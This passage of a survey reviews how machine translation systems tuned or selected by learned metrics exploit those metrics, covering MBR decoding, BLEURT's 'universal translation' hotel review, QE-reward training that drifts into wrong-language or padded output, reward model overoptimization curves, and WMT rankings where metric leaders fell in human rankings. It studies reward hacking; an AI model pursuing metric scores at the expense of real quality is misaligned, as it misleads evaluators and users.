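A metric can also miss errors in otherwise good sentences. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used MBR to find such errors. They drew 100 candidates per sentence from systems translating between German and English, and used two versions of COMET to select among them. In one source sentence, a musician named Green left his band in 1970, but the selected translation, though fluent, gave the year as 1980. In another, the name of the Algerian president Tebboune became "Tebboene". Amrhein and Sennrich noticed several such selections even where most candidates had the correct number or name.

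To see how common this was, they compared the numbers in the source with those in the chosen translations, then checked every mismatch by hand, because a correct translation can write "3 pm" as "15:00".

| Metric used for MBR | Numbers that were genuinely wrong |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ (chrF with word matches added) | 4.6% |
| COMET trained on direct assessment scores | 7.2% |
| COMET trained on MQM scores | 16.6% |

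Amrhein and Sennrich then measured how much different errors lower a COMET score. They introduced a single error into a correct human translation and recorded how far its average score against the same 100 candidates fell. An error in a number lowered the score by 0.037 on average, an error in a name by 0.068 and an error in an ordinary noun by 0.232. The scores of two human translations of the same sentence differed by an average of 0.111. A candidate with the wrong year can therefore outscore a correct one on wording alone.

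The low quality of the pseudo-references explains only part of this. With two human references instead, the penalties rose to 0.068 for numbers and 0.360 for nouns, so the penalty for a wrong number was still only about a fifth of that for a wrong noun.

Amrhein and Sennrich tried to repair COMET by retraining it on its original examples, about 640,000 of them, plus about 61,000 with damaged numbers or names, to which they assigned lower scores. When they reduced those scores the most, the retrained version penalised several kinds of damage to numbers and names more than the same damage to nouns, but it still barely lowered its score when one digit replaced another. Its agreement with human rankings of systems hardly changed. When used for MBR decoding, it preserved numbers better than the original did, though still not as well as BLEU. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the language model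 underlying COMET represents different numbers in nearly the same way, which would be hard to undo with extra examples. Newer metrics have not fully solved the problem, since the best two in Kim and colleagues' tests missed replaced names in about a quarter of cases.

These errors leave a sentence fluent. Optimising for an accuracy metric made the output less accurate, so a conflict between accuracy and fluency cannot explain them.

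### When the metrics report gains that people do not see

A held-out metric may rank translations differently from the metric used for selection. In *RMBR* (2022), translations chosen with COMET scored higher on COMET and BLEU, while those chosen with BLEURT scored higher on BLEURT. Comparing the two neural scores could not settle which were better, but three annotators who ranked different versions of 500 sentences preferred those chosen with COMET.

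Agreement between metrics can also mislead. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) drew 128 candidate translations per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model, and used more than a dozen metrics to choose among them. The table gives some of their average scores over 14 language pairs. XCOMET-XXL and COMET-22 are two versions of COMET, and lower MetricX scores are better.

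| Chosen by | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | COMET-22 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 50.3 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 85.0 | 50.4 |
| COMET-22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 55.3 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 85.7 | 58.6 |

Translations scored best on the metric used to choose them. Choosing by MetricX improved the MetricX score by 0.92 points, nearly three times as much as choosing by XCOMET-XXL did. The translations chosen by MetricX also gained 3.2 points on XCOMET-XXL, which a careful developer would have taken as confirmation of the improvement because XCOMET-XXL was not used to choose them.

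Human raters did not confirm the improvement suggested by neural metrics. Kovacs and colleagues collected MQM annotations for 400 sentences in each of six language pairs, with the same rater marking every version of a given sentence. Choosing translations by a single metric generally did not improve on greedy decoding. In four cases the results were significantly worse, including with MetricX for Chinese into English, although other neural metrics had rated those translations as better.

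The Chinese-to-English annotations show where the errors were. The ensemble in the last column combines multiple metrics. Lower scores are better.

| Text and error type | Greedy decoding | Chosen by MetricX | Chosen by ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| news, fluency | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| news, accuracy | 3.03 | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| user reviews, fluency | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| user reviews, accuracy | 1.23 | 2.36 | 1.35 |
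| manuals, fluency | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| manuals, accuracy | 1.38 | 2.19 | 0.96 |

For user reviews, choosing translations by MetricX more than halved fluency errors but nearly doubled accuracy errors. In one Chinese story, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller answers that it hasn't yet and can go out in the afternoon. Selection by MetricX and by XCOMET-XXL led to a translation that reads easily but wrongly says the seller does not have the item in stock. XCOMET-XXL gave it a perfect score of 1.000, compared with 0.999 for the correct greedy translation.

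Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MetricX is prone to such choices because it compares a candidate only with the pseudo-references, not with the source. If many candidates contain the same fluent invention, such as "my teacher is new", they score well under MBR. This can be only part of the explanation, because XCOMET-XXL does use the source and led to the same choice.

The gains of 2021 may have disappeared because Gemini's greedy translations were already very fluent and had better overall scores than the professional references in all six language pairs. If the earlier gains came mostly from fluency and style, there was little left to improve. The low fluency error scores fit this explanation, but the 2021 study also found fewer mistranslations, so better fluency does not account for all of the earlier gain. The difference may also come from the newer test itself, which used one translation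 system and only one rater per sentence.

### Combining metrics

The ensemble that worked best in this study ranks the 128 candidates by each metric, then chooses the candidate with the best average rank. It includes neural metrics and overlap metrics such as chrF. Over all six language pairs, raters found its translations significantly better than greedy ones, and it was the best method tested for every pair except English–Hindi.

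An ensemble helps when its members make different mistakes. For the seller's answer, COMET-22 and the QE metric CometKiwi scored the translation about stock lower than the correct one, which offset the high scores from MetricX and XCOMET-XXL. The ensemble chose "The seller said not yet, it will be shipped in the afternoon", which is accurate but a little clumsy. It has two minor fluency errors, compared with one in the greedy version.

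In the Chinese–English manuals, however, the ensemble reduced accuracy errors but increased fluency errors, and in the news it did slightly worse than greedy decoding on both. The result for the manuals is consistent with a tradeoff, but with so few sentences of each kind it could easily be chance.

Ensembles need more computation because every metric has to score the candidates. Kovacs and colleagues reduced this computation by using QE metrics to pick the best 32 candidates before running MBR on those. With 32 candidates instead of 128, MBR needs about a sixteenth as many comparisons per metric.

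### Metric interference

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, use the term metric interference for any case where the same metric, or a related one, influences a system's output and then evaluates it. They compared an indirect form with a direct one. In the indirect form, a quality estimation (QE) metric selected 80,000 training examples from a pool of 10 million. Models trained on these examples scored highest on the metric used for selection, but they also generally outscored a model trained on random examples on both neural and overlap metrics.

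Interference was stronger with MBR. The team drew 20 candidates per sentence from Tower-v2, a language model specialised for translation. For English into Chinese, the scores were:

| Chosen by | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 | 43.23 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 | 39.75 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 | 38.91 |

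When two unrelated systems differ by more than one COMET point, people normally prefer the higher-scoring one more than 90% of the time. Here the COMET score rose by that much, but the BLEURT score fell slightly.

The researchers then looked at individual sentences. When they replaced the model with one ten times as large, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for over 70% of sentences. When they kept the model and chose translations by COMET instead, that share fell to about 63%, and in about a third of sentences COMET rose while chrF fell. Even where chrF did not change, COMET rose by almost two points on average.

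A drop in chrF might only reflect freer wording, so Pombal and colleagues repeated the comparison with human scores from WMT's 2024 evaluation. COMET again overrated a system that had used it to select translations. Selecting with BLEURT, a related metric, also inflated COMET scores, though less, presumably because the two metrics are trained on similar data and their scores for individual sentences correlate at 0.75.

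MintAdjust, a proposed correction, estimates what a system's COMET score would be if COMET had not been used to choose its translations. It learns to predict COMET scores from several other metrics, using translations that were not selected with COMET. For a system that did use COMET, the prediction replaces the real score. Selecting with COMET also inflates the other metrics, but less so, and the hope is that their biases partly cancel out.

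The team tested this on a system that its makers had entered in WMT's 2024 task. It led the automatic ranking for every language pair, but not the human ranking. The team measured the metric's agreement with people by soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, this is $1-|p_h-p_m|$, where $p_h$ and $p_m$ are the p-values for one system's advantage over the other, calculated from human and metric scores respectively, so a perfect match scores 1.

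| Evaluation method | All pairs with the selected system | Pairs with strong rivals |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, the selecting metric | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| XCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

MintAdjust's lead over uncorrected COMET is negligible over all pairs and small against strong rivals. A version that used only reference-based metrics, and learned from all the other systems, reached 0.8656 over all pairs. But the researchers tried many versions on the same data, so some of that advantage may be luck. The more useful result is that switching from COMET to MetricX or XCOMET, the usual precaution, did not make the evaluation more reliable.

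### Removing noise from the comparisons

Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tried to reduce inflation without adding metrics. One of their examples shows how selection by an overlap metric can damage fluency. With chrF as the utility, MBR chose a translation with the odd German verb "postponieren", modelled on English "postpone", where the reference had the ordinary "verschieben". The translation scored higher on chrF and lower on COMET.

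Their method starts from the table of pairwise scores, the matrix *M*, with a row for each candidate and a column for each pseudo-reference. They assume that the real consensus forms a simple pattern across the table, while the metric's quirks appear as irregular noise. After putting the scores on a standard scale, they apply singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes the table as a sum of simple patterns, from the strongest to the weakest:

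$$M=\sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top}+\sigma_2u_2v_2^{\top}+\dots$$

Each $u_i$ holds one value per candidate, each $v_i$ holds one value per pseudo-reference, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the pattern. The method keeps the first *k* patterns, rebuilds the table from them and chooses the candidate with the highest average. With *k* = 1, this amounts to a weighted average in which pseudo-references that follow the common pattern count more than unusual ones.

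For English into German, ordinary MBR with BLEURT and 256 candidates raised BLEURT from 53.8 to 61.1 and lowered BLEU from 23.2 to 21.8. Compared with ordinary MBR, keeping one pattern lowered BLEURT by 1.0 point and raised BLEU by 0.6 and COMET by 0.1. Keeping two patterns had smaller effects. The method did not help when BLEU was the utility, and when COMET was the utility the differences were mostly under 0.2 points. These are automatic scores, and a higher BLEU score may only mean more conventional wording. Whether readers would notice the difference is unknown.

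### More candidates

Soetedjo and colleagues warn that a larger search gives MBR more chances to exploit a metric's quirks, but their experiment does not test this because they kept 256 candidates throughout and varied only the number of pseudo-references, from 4 to 256. In ordinary MBR, adding pseudo-references raised nearly all the scores, including those from metrics not used for selection. More pseudo-references make each candidate's average score more reliable, whereas more candidates make it more likely that the metric will overrate one of them.

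In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) used four language models to translate 960 English sentences into Spanish, Russian and German, varying the number of candidates up to 1,024 per sentence. They measured how many candidates each sentence needed to reach 95% of its total gain. With Tower-Plus, a small translation model, about 60% of sentences reached that point by 128 candidates, and the rest needed more. For MBR, the best sign that a sentence's translation would keep improving was a large variety of meanings among its candidates.

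However, the main MBR experiment used COMET-22 both to choose the translations and to measure the gain, though it measured the gain against human references. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe how the score responds to more search. When a sentence's candidates differ widely in meaning, the system is also most uncertain about the source's meaning. Some of the late gains on these sentences could come from fluent mistranslations that COMET overrates, like the seller with nothing in stock.

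None of these studies had people rate fluency as the number of candidates grew. Freitag and colleagues tracked only BLEURT. For English into German, eight candidates were enough to beat beam search on BLEURT, and the score was still rising at 1,000. Their human raters saw ordinary output and output chosen from 1,000 candidates, while Kovacs and colleagues' raters saw ordinary output and output chosen from 128. Neither group saw output chosen from an intermediate number of candidates. If readers' ratings rise and then fall, the turning point could be at ten candidates or at five hundred.

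## 2022–2024: training systems on neural metrics

When a developer uses a neural metric only to choose among a system's translations, the damage is limited because the system itself does not change. A nonsensical sentence that the system would write once in a million attempts will hardly ever appear among 128 candidates, however highly the metric would score it. Training removes this limit because each round starts from the system that the last round changed. Over many small changes, the system can come to write sentences that it would almost never have written before.

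### The same hotel review for every sentence

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, researchers at Nanjing University and ByteDance trained translation systems on six metrics to look for weaknesses in the metrics. The six were BLEU, BERTScore, BARTScore, BLEURT, COMET and UniTE. The last three were trained to predict human ratings. BERTScore and BARTScore use a general language model and were not trained on human ratings. BERTScore matches words in the candidate and the reference by meaning, and BARTScore uses the language model's probability of one text given another.

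The team first trained systems in the ordinary way to translate from English into German, Chinese and Finnish and back. They then continued with minimum risk training on one metric at a time, using 12 candidates per sentence, and kept the version of each system that scored highest on its training metric. For English into German, the scores changed as follows:

| Trained on | That metric | BLEU | BLEURT | COMET |
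|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| BARTScore | +92% | −100% | −80% | −574% |
| BLEURT | +15% | −100% | +15% | −435% |
| COMET | +13% | −15% | +1.7% | +13% |
| UniTE | +19% | −32% | −0.4% | +2.7% |

A fall of more than 100% means a positive score became negative. Training on BLEU changed nothing, because the researchers had already used BLEU to pick the starting system.

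The system trained on BLEURT learned to output a German hotel review regardless of the source sentence. In the review, the hotel's location is basically excellent, and the staff are largely obliging and "hilfehilfsbereit", a non-word that means something like "helphelpful". Of the 3,003 test sentences, 689 had exactly this translation, and another 386 had one that differed by a single capital letter. The entropy of the output, which measures how evenly it spreads over different sentences, was 6.58 bits, about the same as if the system had used just 96 sentences equally often. The human references had 11.55 bits, so practically all of them were different.

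The researchers call such a sentence a universal translation, because BLEURT scores it highly against any reference:

| Reference | BLEURT score of the hotel review |
|---|---|
| 123 | 0.87 |
| a | 0.90 |
| May the sunshine always be with you. | 0.83 |

For comparison, *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best English–German entry at WMT 2022 averaged 0.78 against real references.

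Training on BLEURT failed in the same way for English into Chinese, where BLEU fell by 97%. For English into Finnish, BLEU fell by half. Training on BLEURT did no such harm in the three directions into English, where COMET rose by 1% to 12%. In those directions, BLEURT peaked after 100 to 550 training steps, compared with 5,750 for English into German, so the model apparently never learned a sentence that exploited the metric.

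Systems trained on BARTScore did worse, with BLEU falling by 98% or more in five of the six directions. The German–English system often wrote "Mallorca!" over and over. The researchers blame the metric's design, because language models tend to assign high probability to simple, repetitive text. With a different version of BARTScore, they also found universal suffixes, which are meaningless endings that a system could add to a correct translation without lowering its score.

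They suspect that training data caused BLEURT's universal translation. The English–German training texts contain many hotel reviews, so the system could easily write another one. BLEURT's own training data included many artificial examples, which may have made it too lenient with this kind of text. A universal translation needs both a system that can produce the sentence and a metric that overrates it.

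COMET and UniTE showed no such collapse, but this is only weak evidence that they are safe to train on. Training on either lowered BLEU in all six directions, which could mean freer wording or mistakes that neither metric detects. Both use the same underlying language model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers warn that comparing metrics cannot reveal a fault that all of them share, and no human raters judged the output.

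### Two repairs

One way to prevent the collapse is to mix minimum risk training with ordinary training, much as Google had done in its reinforcement learning:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{risk}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{likelihood}}$$

A system that outputs a hotel review for every source gives the reference translation a very low probability, which the second term penalises. With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, scores rose on the three metrics trained on human ratings (BLEURT, COMET and UniTE) and stayed steady on the other three. When the researchers used minimum risk training alone and stopped before the collapse, BLEURT, COMET and UniTE gained more, but BLEU and BERTScore fell.

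The team also tried training on two metrics at once. With BLEURT and BERTScore, the repeated sentences disappeared and the entropy returned to 11.55 bits. With BLEURT and COMET, the COMET and UniTE scores each rose by about 14.5%, compared with 13% and 11% when training on COMET alone. The hotel review could no longer get the best score because a second metric rated it very low. These results show that the repairs prevent a collapse, but automatic scores cannot show whether readers would prefer the repaired systems to the ones from before minimum risk training.

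### Quality estimation as a reward

Quality estimation (QE) needs no reference translations, so it would let developers train on any text in the source language. He et al. tested this with a method called RAFT. In each round, the system translates 1,024 sentences eight times each, a QE model picks the best translation of each sentence, and the system trains on those translations. The next round uses the updated system.

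They started with Llama 2, a general language model with 7 billion parameters, and NLLB, a translation model with 1.3 billion, both of which they had already trained on ordinary translations. Each model learned four translation directions at once, either English to and from German and Chinese, which have plenty of data, or Ukrainian to and from English and Czech, which have less. BLEURT was the main held-out metric. It was usable despite its universal translations because these systems had not been trained on it.

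When the researchers used a QE version of COMET as the reward, the reward rose while BLEURT fell in three of the four combinations. In two of these, BLEURT rose before it fell, which is the pattern of over-optimisation. In the third, it fell from the start. Two other QE models gave similar curves in most cases.

One Chinese sentence introduces a rule for drinking Red Label whisky. The reward model gave these scores to three translations:

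| Translation | Reward |
|---|---|
| correct English | 2.84 |
| the same, followed by five invented rules about responsible drinking | 5.60 |
| German instead of English | 4.58 |

The most common errors fell into two groups: translations of the wrong length, including those that repeat themselves, and translations in the wrong language, including copies of the source. Both were rare in the early and middle rounds but could increase suddenly later.

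For example, suppose a system writes one translation in 1,000 in the wrong language, and the QE model picks such a translation whenever it is among the eight candidates. Then $1-0.999^8$, or 0.8%, of the selected translations will be in the wrong language. If the system, once trained on them, makes the error at the same rate, the share grows to 6% after the second round, 40% after the third and 98% after the fourth. An error rare enough to overlook at first can therefore spread to almost every translation. Real training is slower, since one round changes a system only a little and the QE model does not always pick the translation in the wrong language.

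To stop this, He and colleagues added a penalty to the reward *r* for a translation *y* of the source *x*:

$$r^{+}(x,y)=\begin{cases}r(x,y)-P & \text{if } |y|/|x| \text{ is outside } [L,U] \text{ or } y \text{ is in the wrong language}\\ r(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

*P* is infinite, so a candidate that breaks either rule can never win. The length rule is strict because *L* and *U* cover only the most frequent half of the length ratios in the training data, so about half of the existing translations would have broken it.

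The table gives average BLEURT scores on the test sets:

| Model and languages | Before | QE reward | QE reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, more data | 67.6 | 69.7 | 70.3 |
| Llama 2, less data | 58.6 | 69.6 | 69.5 |
| NLLB, more data | 61.2 | 61.7 | 63.1 |
| NLLB, less data | 59.4 | 41.4 | 65.9 |

The penalty turned the worst result, a loss of 18 points, into a gain of 6.5. It also made the reward rise more slowly, and in one case the reward fell while BLEURT rose. Much of the reward that systems received without the penalty must therefore have come from errors.

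COMET alone would not have shown the failure in the last row. For Czech into Ukrainian, COMET rose from 57.3 to 73.8, while BLEURT fell from 43.4 to 30.1 and chrF from 25.7 to 10.3. The researchers read the output and found many translations in the wrong language. They suspect that COMET does not detect this error because COMET resembles the QE model used as the reward.

Rules only catch errors that someone has thought of. With UniTE as the reward, NLLB lost 0.2 BLEURT points on the languages with more data without the penalty, and 0.7 with it. He et al. think that other kinds of errors were responsible. For example, invented content of a normal length would pass both checks. They also tried minimum risk training with a QE reward, which over-optimised without the penalty and was unstable with it.

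Professional translators then compared Llama 2 before and after training with the penalty. They judged the new translation better or equally good in 92.5% of cases for English into Chinese and 87.3% for Chinese into English. These figures include ties, so they do not show how often the translation improved. The translators did not rate the systems trained without the penalty, so the evidence that those systems got worse comes from BLEURT, chrF and the researchers' own reading.

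Both bad translations in the whisky example read easily but are inaccurate, as are the translations with wrong numbers that were chosen using COMET. These errors come from mistakes in the metric.

### One round of fine-tuning

Training on metric-selected translations can also improve human ratings. In *MBR and QE Finetuning*, Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues (2023) wanted the benefits of selection without the extra computation at translation time. Scoring 256 candidates for MBR took more than seven minutes per sentence on a specialised chip. They selected translations once, for up to 200,000 English sentences, and trained a system on the results, which then translated with ordinary beam search. They used BLEURT to select by MBR and a QE version of MetricX to select by QE.

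Nine professional translators marked errors in the output of five English–German systems. A lower MQM score is better.

| System | COMET | MQM error score |
|---|---|---|
| starting system, beam search | 57.8 | 1.42 |
| starting system, QE reranking | 59.2 | 1.29 |
| fine-tuned on human references | 61.0 | 1.18 |
| fine-tuned on references, then on its own QE-selected output | 61.1 | 1.10 |
| fine-tuned on references, then on QE-selected output from PaLM 2 | 62.4 | 1.09 |

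PaLM 2 is a Google language model, much larger than the system trained on its output. Human references brought the biggest single improvement. Training on QE-selected output lowered the error score by another 7 to 8%. COMET ranked all five systems in the same order as the translators did, but the sizes of the gains did not match. Replacing the system's own output with PaLM 2's added 1.2 COMET points but lowered the error score by only 0.014. The translators did not rate any system trained on MBR-selected output, though one of these had the highest COMET score of all.

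Several differences from RAFT may explain why Finkelstein and colleagues saw no collapse. They selected translations once from a fixed system, so errors could not multiply from round to round. They used epsilon sampling, which excludes very improbable words. Their English–German system also translated in only one direction and was very unlikely to drift into a third language.

They did find that using the same metric for both training and choosing translations could lower scores on another metric. A system trained on BLEURT-selected output scored 58.0 on COMET with beam search. When they also used BLEURT to choose its translations, the COMET score fell to 55.2, but when they used the QE metric instead, it rose to 60.0. COMET and BLEURT were trained on the same human ratings, so if anything COMET should have overrated the system that used BLEURT twice.

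A second round of QE selection and training also removed most of the gain from the first. COMET rose from 57.8 to 59.6 after the first round, then fell to 58.1 after the second. This is less clearly over-optimisation, because MetricX, which is closely related to the metric used for selection, also fell after the second round.

The trained system did about as well when it learned from the best of 32 translations per sentence as from the best of 256, and in both cases it scored higher on COMET than the selected translations it had learned from. Perhaps a system learns the general patterns of good translations more easily than one-off sentences that the metric happened to overrate. However, repeated training can make an occasional error common, as RAFT did with output in the wrong language.

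### A curve with a peak

The experiments so far do not show how far a developer can optimise a learned score before quality falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives a general answer, though for language models that follow written instructions rather than for translation. Measuring true quality at every stage would have required too many human ratings, so the OpenAI researchers used scores from a large reward model instead and called them the gold reward. They used this model to label pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels, and tracked the gold reward as they optimised a language model against the smaller ones.

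To measure how far optimisation had moved the language model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from its starting version $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The divergence is the average, over the texts that the optimised model writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of each text's new probability to its old one. If every text it now writes is 55 times as probable as before, the divergence is about 4. Choosing the best of *n* candidates also changes which texts are produced, giving a divergence of $\log n-(n-1)/n$.

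With *d* as the square root of the divergence, the gold reward followed one formula for best-of-*n* selection and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here *R* is the gain over the starting model. The constant α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it later. Both constants depend on the reward model. Quality peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ with selection and at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ with reinforcement learning.

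With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve for selection looks like this:

| Candidates | KL divergence | *d* | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 (peak) | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Ten candidates are enough for most of the gain. Beyond 147 candidates, true quality falls, slowly at first, and at about 24 million the improvement would be gone. The score used for selection keeps rising throughout, roughly in proportion to *d*, so a developer who saw only that score would have no reason to stop.

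The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula after experiments with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence to produce the same rise and fall, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. At equal scores from the smaller reward model, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak.

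In this experiment, true quality is a single number, with no separate accuracy and fluency scores that could conflict, yet it still rises and then falls. Errors in the learned score are therefore enough to produce the pattern. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation moves the model towards texts unlike those the reward model was trained on. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their curves fell less steeply, as one would expect if errors in the score caused the fall.

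A KL divergence penalty, which developers often add to keep a model close to its starting point, only had the effect of stopping training earlier on the same curve. The ordinary training loss in the BLEURT experiments may do more, because it uses the reference translations as well as limiting how far the system changes.

These curves come from a synthetic test that used a reward model in place of people. That model's mistakes may resemble those of the smaller models trained on its labels, and the test leaves out any difference between the gold reward and what people want. Two of He and colleagues' training curves for translation also rise and then fall, but they plot BLEURT, another imperfect score. In 2025 Li and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall when GPT-4o judged subtitles from a language model trained on a learned reward.

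*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. As training moved the model further from its starting point, how often GPT-4 preferred its answers rose and then fell. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a curve quadratic in the KL divergence, but a curve quadratic in *d*, like the formula for selection, fitted about equally well. The rise and fall is therefore better established than its exact formula.

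The original study did not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. In a simplified model where the true quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the gain from *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K* cannot exceed

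$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* passes the logarithm, moving further from the starting model cannot raise the limit, and the developer risks over-optimisation. The logarithm makes extra data surprisingly weak. If *p* is 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about a third. In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted dependence on data fitted closely, though the true reward was again the score of a large model. If translation metrics behave similarly, collecting more human ratings of the same kind would move the peak only slowly.

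## 2024–2026: rankings by metric and by people

Much of the evidence on training and selection comes from one automatic score rising while another falls, but WMT's general translation task also uses human judgments. In 2024 and 2025, the organisers ranked the same systems both by automatic metrics and by professional annotators' scores. A system optimised for one of those metrics should place higher in the automatic ranking than in the human one. In both years, the system that led the automatic ranking placed lower in the human ranking. But the systems differed in many other ways, some of which could also explain the gap.

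### 2024: Tower-v2 and COMET

The translation company Unbabel entered Tower-v2, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Unbabel chose the model's translations by MBR decoding with COMET, a metric that the organisers also used for their automatic ranking.

Tower-v2 came first in the automatic ranking for all 11 language pairs, but annotators using Error Span Annotation (ESA) put it in the winning cluster for eight. A cluster is a group of systems whose scores are too close to separate statistically, so a language pair can have several winners. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's general language model, was in the winning cluster for nine pairs, so the two systems shared the win in at least six.

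Systems that tie for first place can still differ in quality. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that WMT's own ESA scores for a sample of eight systems put seven of them in one cluster. A more detailed protocol separated the same eight into seven clusters, and a new round of ESA separated them into six.

Kocmi and colleagues thought that the double use of COMET probably explained why Tower-v2 did better with metrics than with people. Pombal and colleagues' later analysis supports this. Still, the annotators ranked Tower-v2 above every other participating team's system, so choosing by COMET seems to have exaggerated a real lead over the other teams. An ESA score combines meaning and style, so the ranking does not show whether Tower-v2 lost points for accuracy or for fluency.

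### 2025: a small model in first place

In August 2025 the organisers published an automatic ranking before the human evaluation. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that it might favour systems that choose their output by QE or MBR. To reduce this bias, they combined five scores. Three came from learned metrics: MetricX and XCOMET, which used the references, and the QE metric CometKiwi. The other two came from language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A, which judged each translation without a reference.

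To put the five scores on a common scale, the organisers used this formula for each one:

$$z=\frac{x-\text{median}}{\text{best}-\text{25th percentile}}$$

Here *x* is a system's average score, and the other three quantities come from all the systems for that language pair. They averaged the five values with equal weights, then rescaled the average so that the best system got 1 and the worst of *N* systems got *N*.

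Shy-hunyuan-MT, a Tencent model with only 7 billion parameters, came first in nearly every language pair. The scores for English into Egyptian Arabic show how it ranked so high. The last two columns give the results of applying the formula to the published scores of all 37 systems.

| Score | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shy-hunyuan-MT, scaled | Gemini 2.5 Pro, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
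| CometKiwi | 0.658 | 0.552 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| MetricX | −5.7 | −7.6 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| XCOMET | 0.388 | 0.267 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 75.0 | 84.5 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Command A as judge | 76.3 | 79.5 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| average | | | 0.62 | 0.32 |

All three learned metrics put Shy-hunyuan-MT well ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's general language model, but both language-model judges scored Gemini higher. Because the metrics and judges had equal weights, the learned metrics decided the result, and Gemini's final value was 5.6. If the organisers had used only the two judges, Gemini would have come first and Shy-hunyuan-MT eighth.

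The annotators' ranking was closer to the judges'. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report that Gemini 2.5 Pro won in 14 language pairs. People rated Shy-hunyuan-MT, which had led the automatic ranking in all but one pair, considerably lower than the top systems. It was still strong for its size. In WMT's separate "constrained" category, for systems with at most 20 billion parameters and published weights, it was in the winning cluster for 10 language pairs, more than any other system.

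### Size, coverage and difficulty

The difference in model size is the most obvious alternative explanation to over-optimisation. Google has not published the size of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it is surely much larger than 7 billion parameters, and the organisers let it reason without a limit, which multiplied its output by 6.6. A larger model may translate more names and technical terms correctly. Learned metrics often miss errors in these, so they could overrate a small, fluent model even if it had not been optimised for those metrics.

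But small size alone doesn't produce high metric scores. For Egyptian Arabic, the seven systems with the highest CometKiwi scores were all entered by competing teams. Gemma 3 12B, a small general model that the organisers prompted, scored only 0.529. By contrast, the five systems that GPT-4.1 rated highest were all general models prompted by the organisers. Competing teams had a reason to optimise for metrics, and Kocmi and colleagues say that some models had been optimised for the metrics used in the ranking, either in training or when choosing output. Some teams had also used the language-model judges' prompt as a reward in training, so the judges were not fully independent either.

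Egyptian Arabic may exaggerate the split, because a metric trained mostly on standard Arabic could penalise correct dialect. The English-to-Czech scores do not have this problem. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first there too, but GPT-4.1 ranked it third, so the disagreement was mild. The disagreement was much larger for Laniqo, a 9-billion-parameter entry with the second-highest XCOMET score. GPT-4.1 gave Laniqo 69.9 out of 100 and scored 29 other systems higher.

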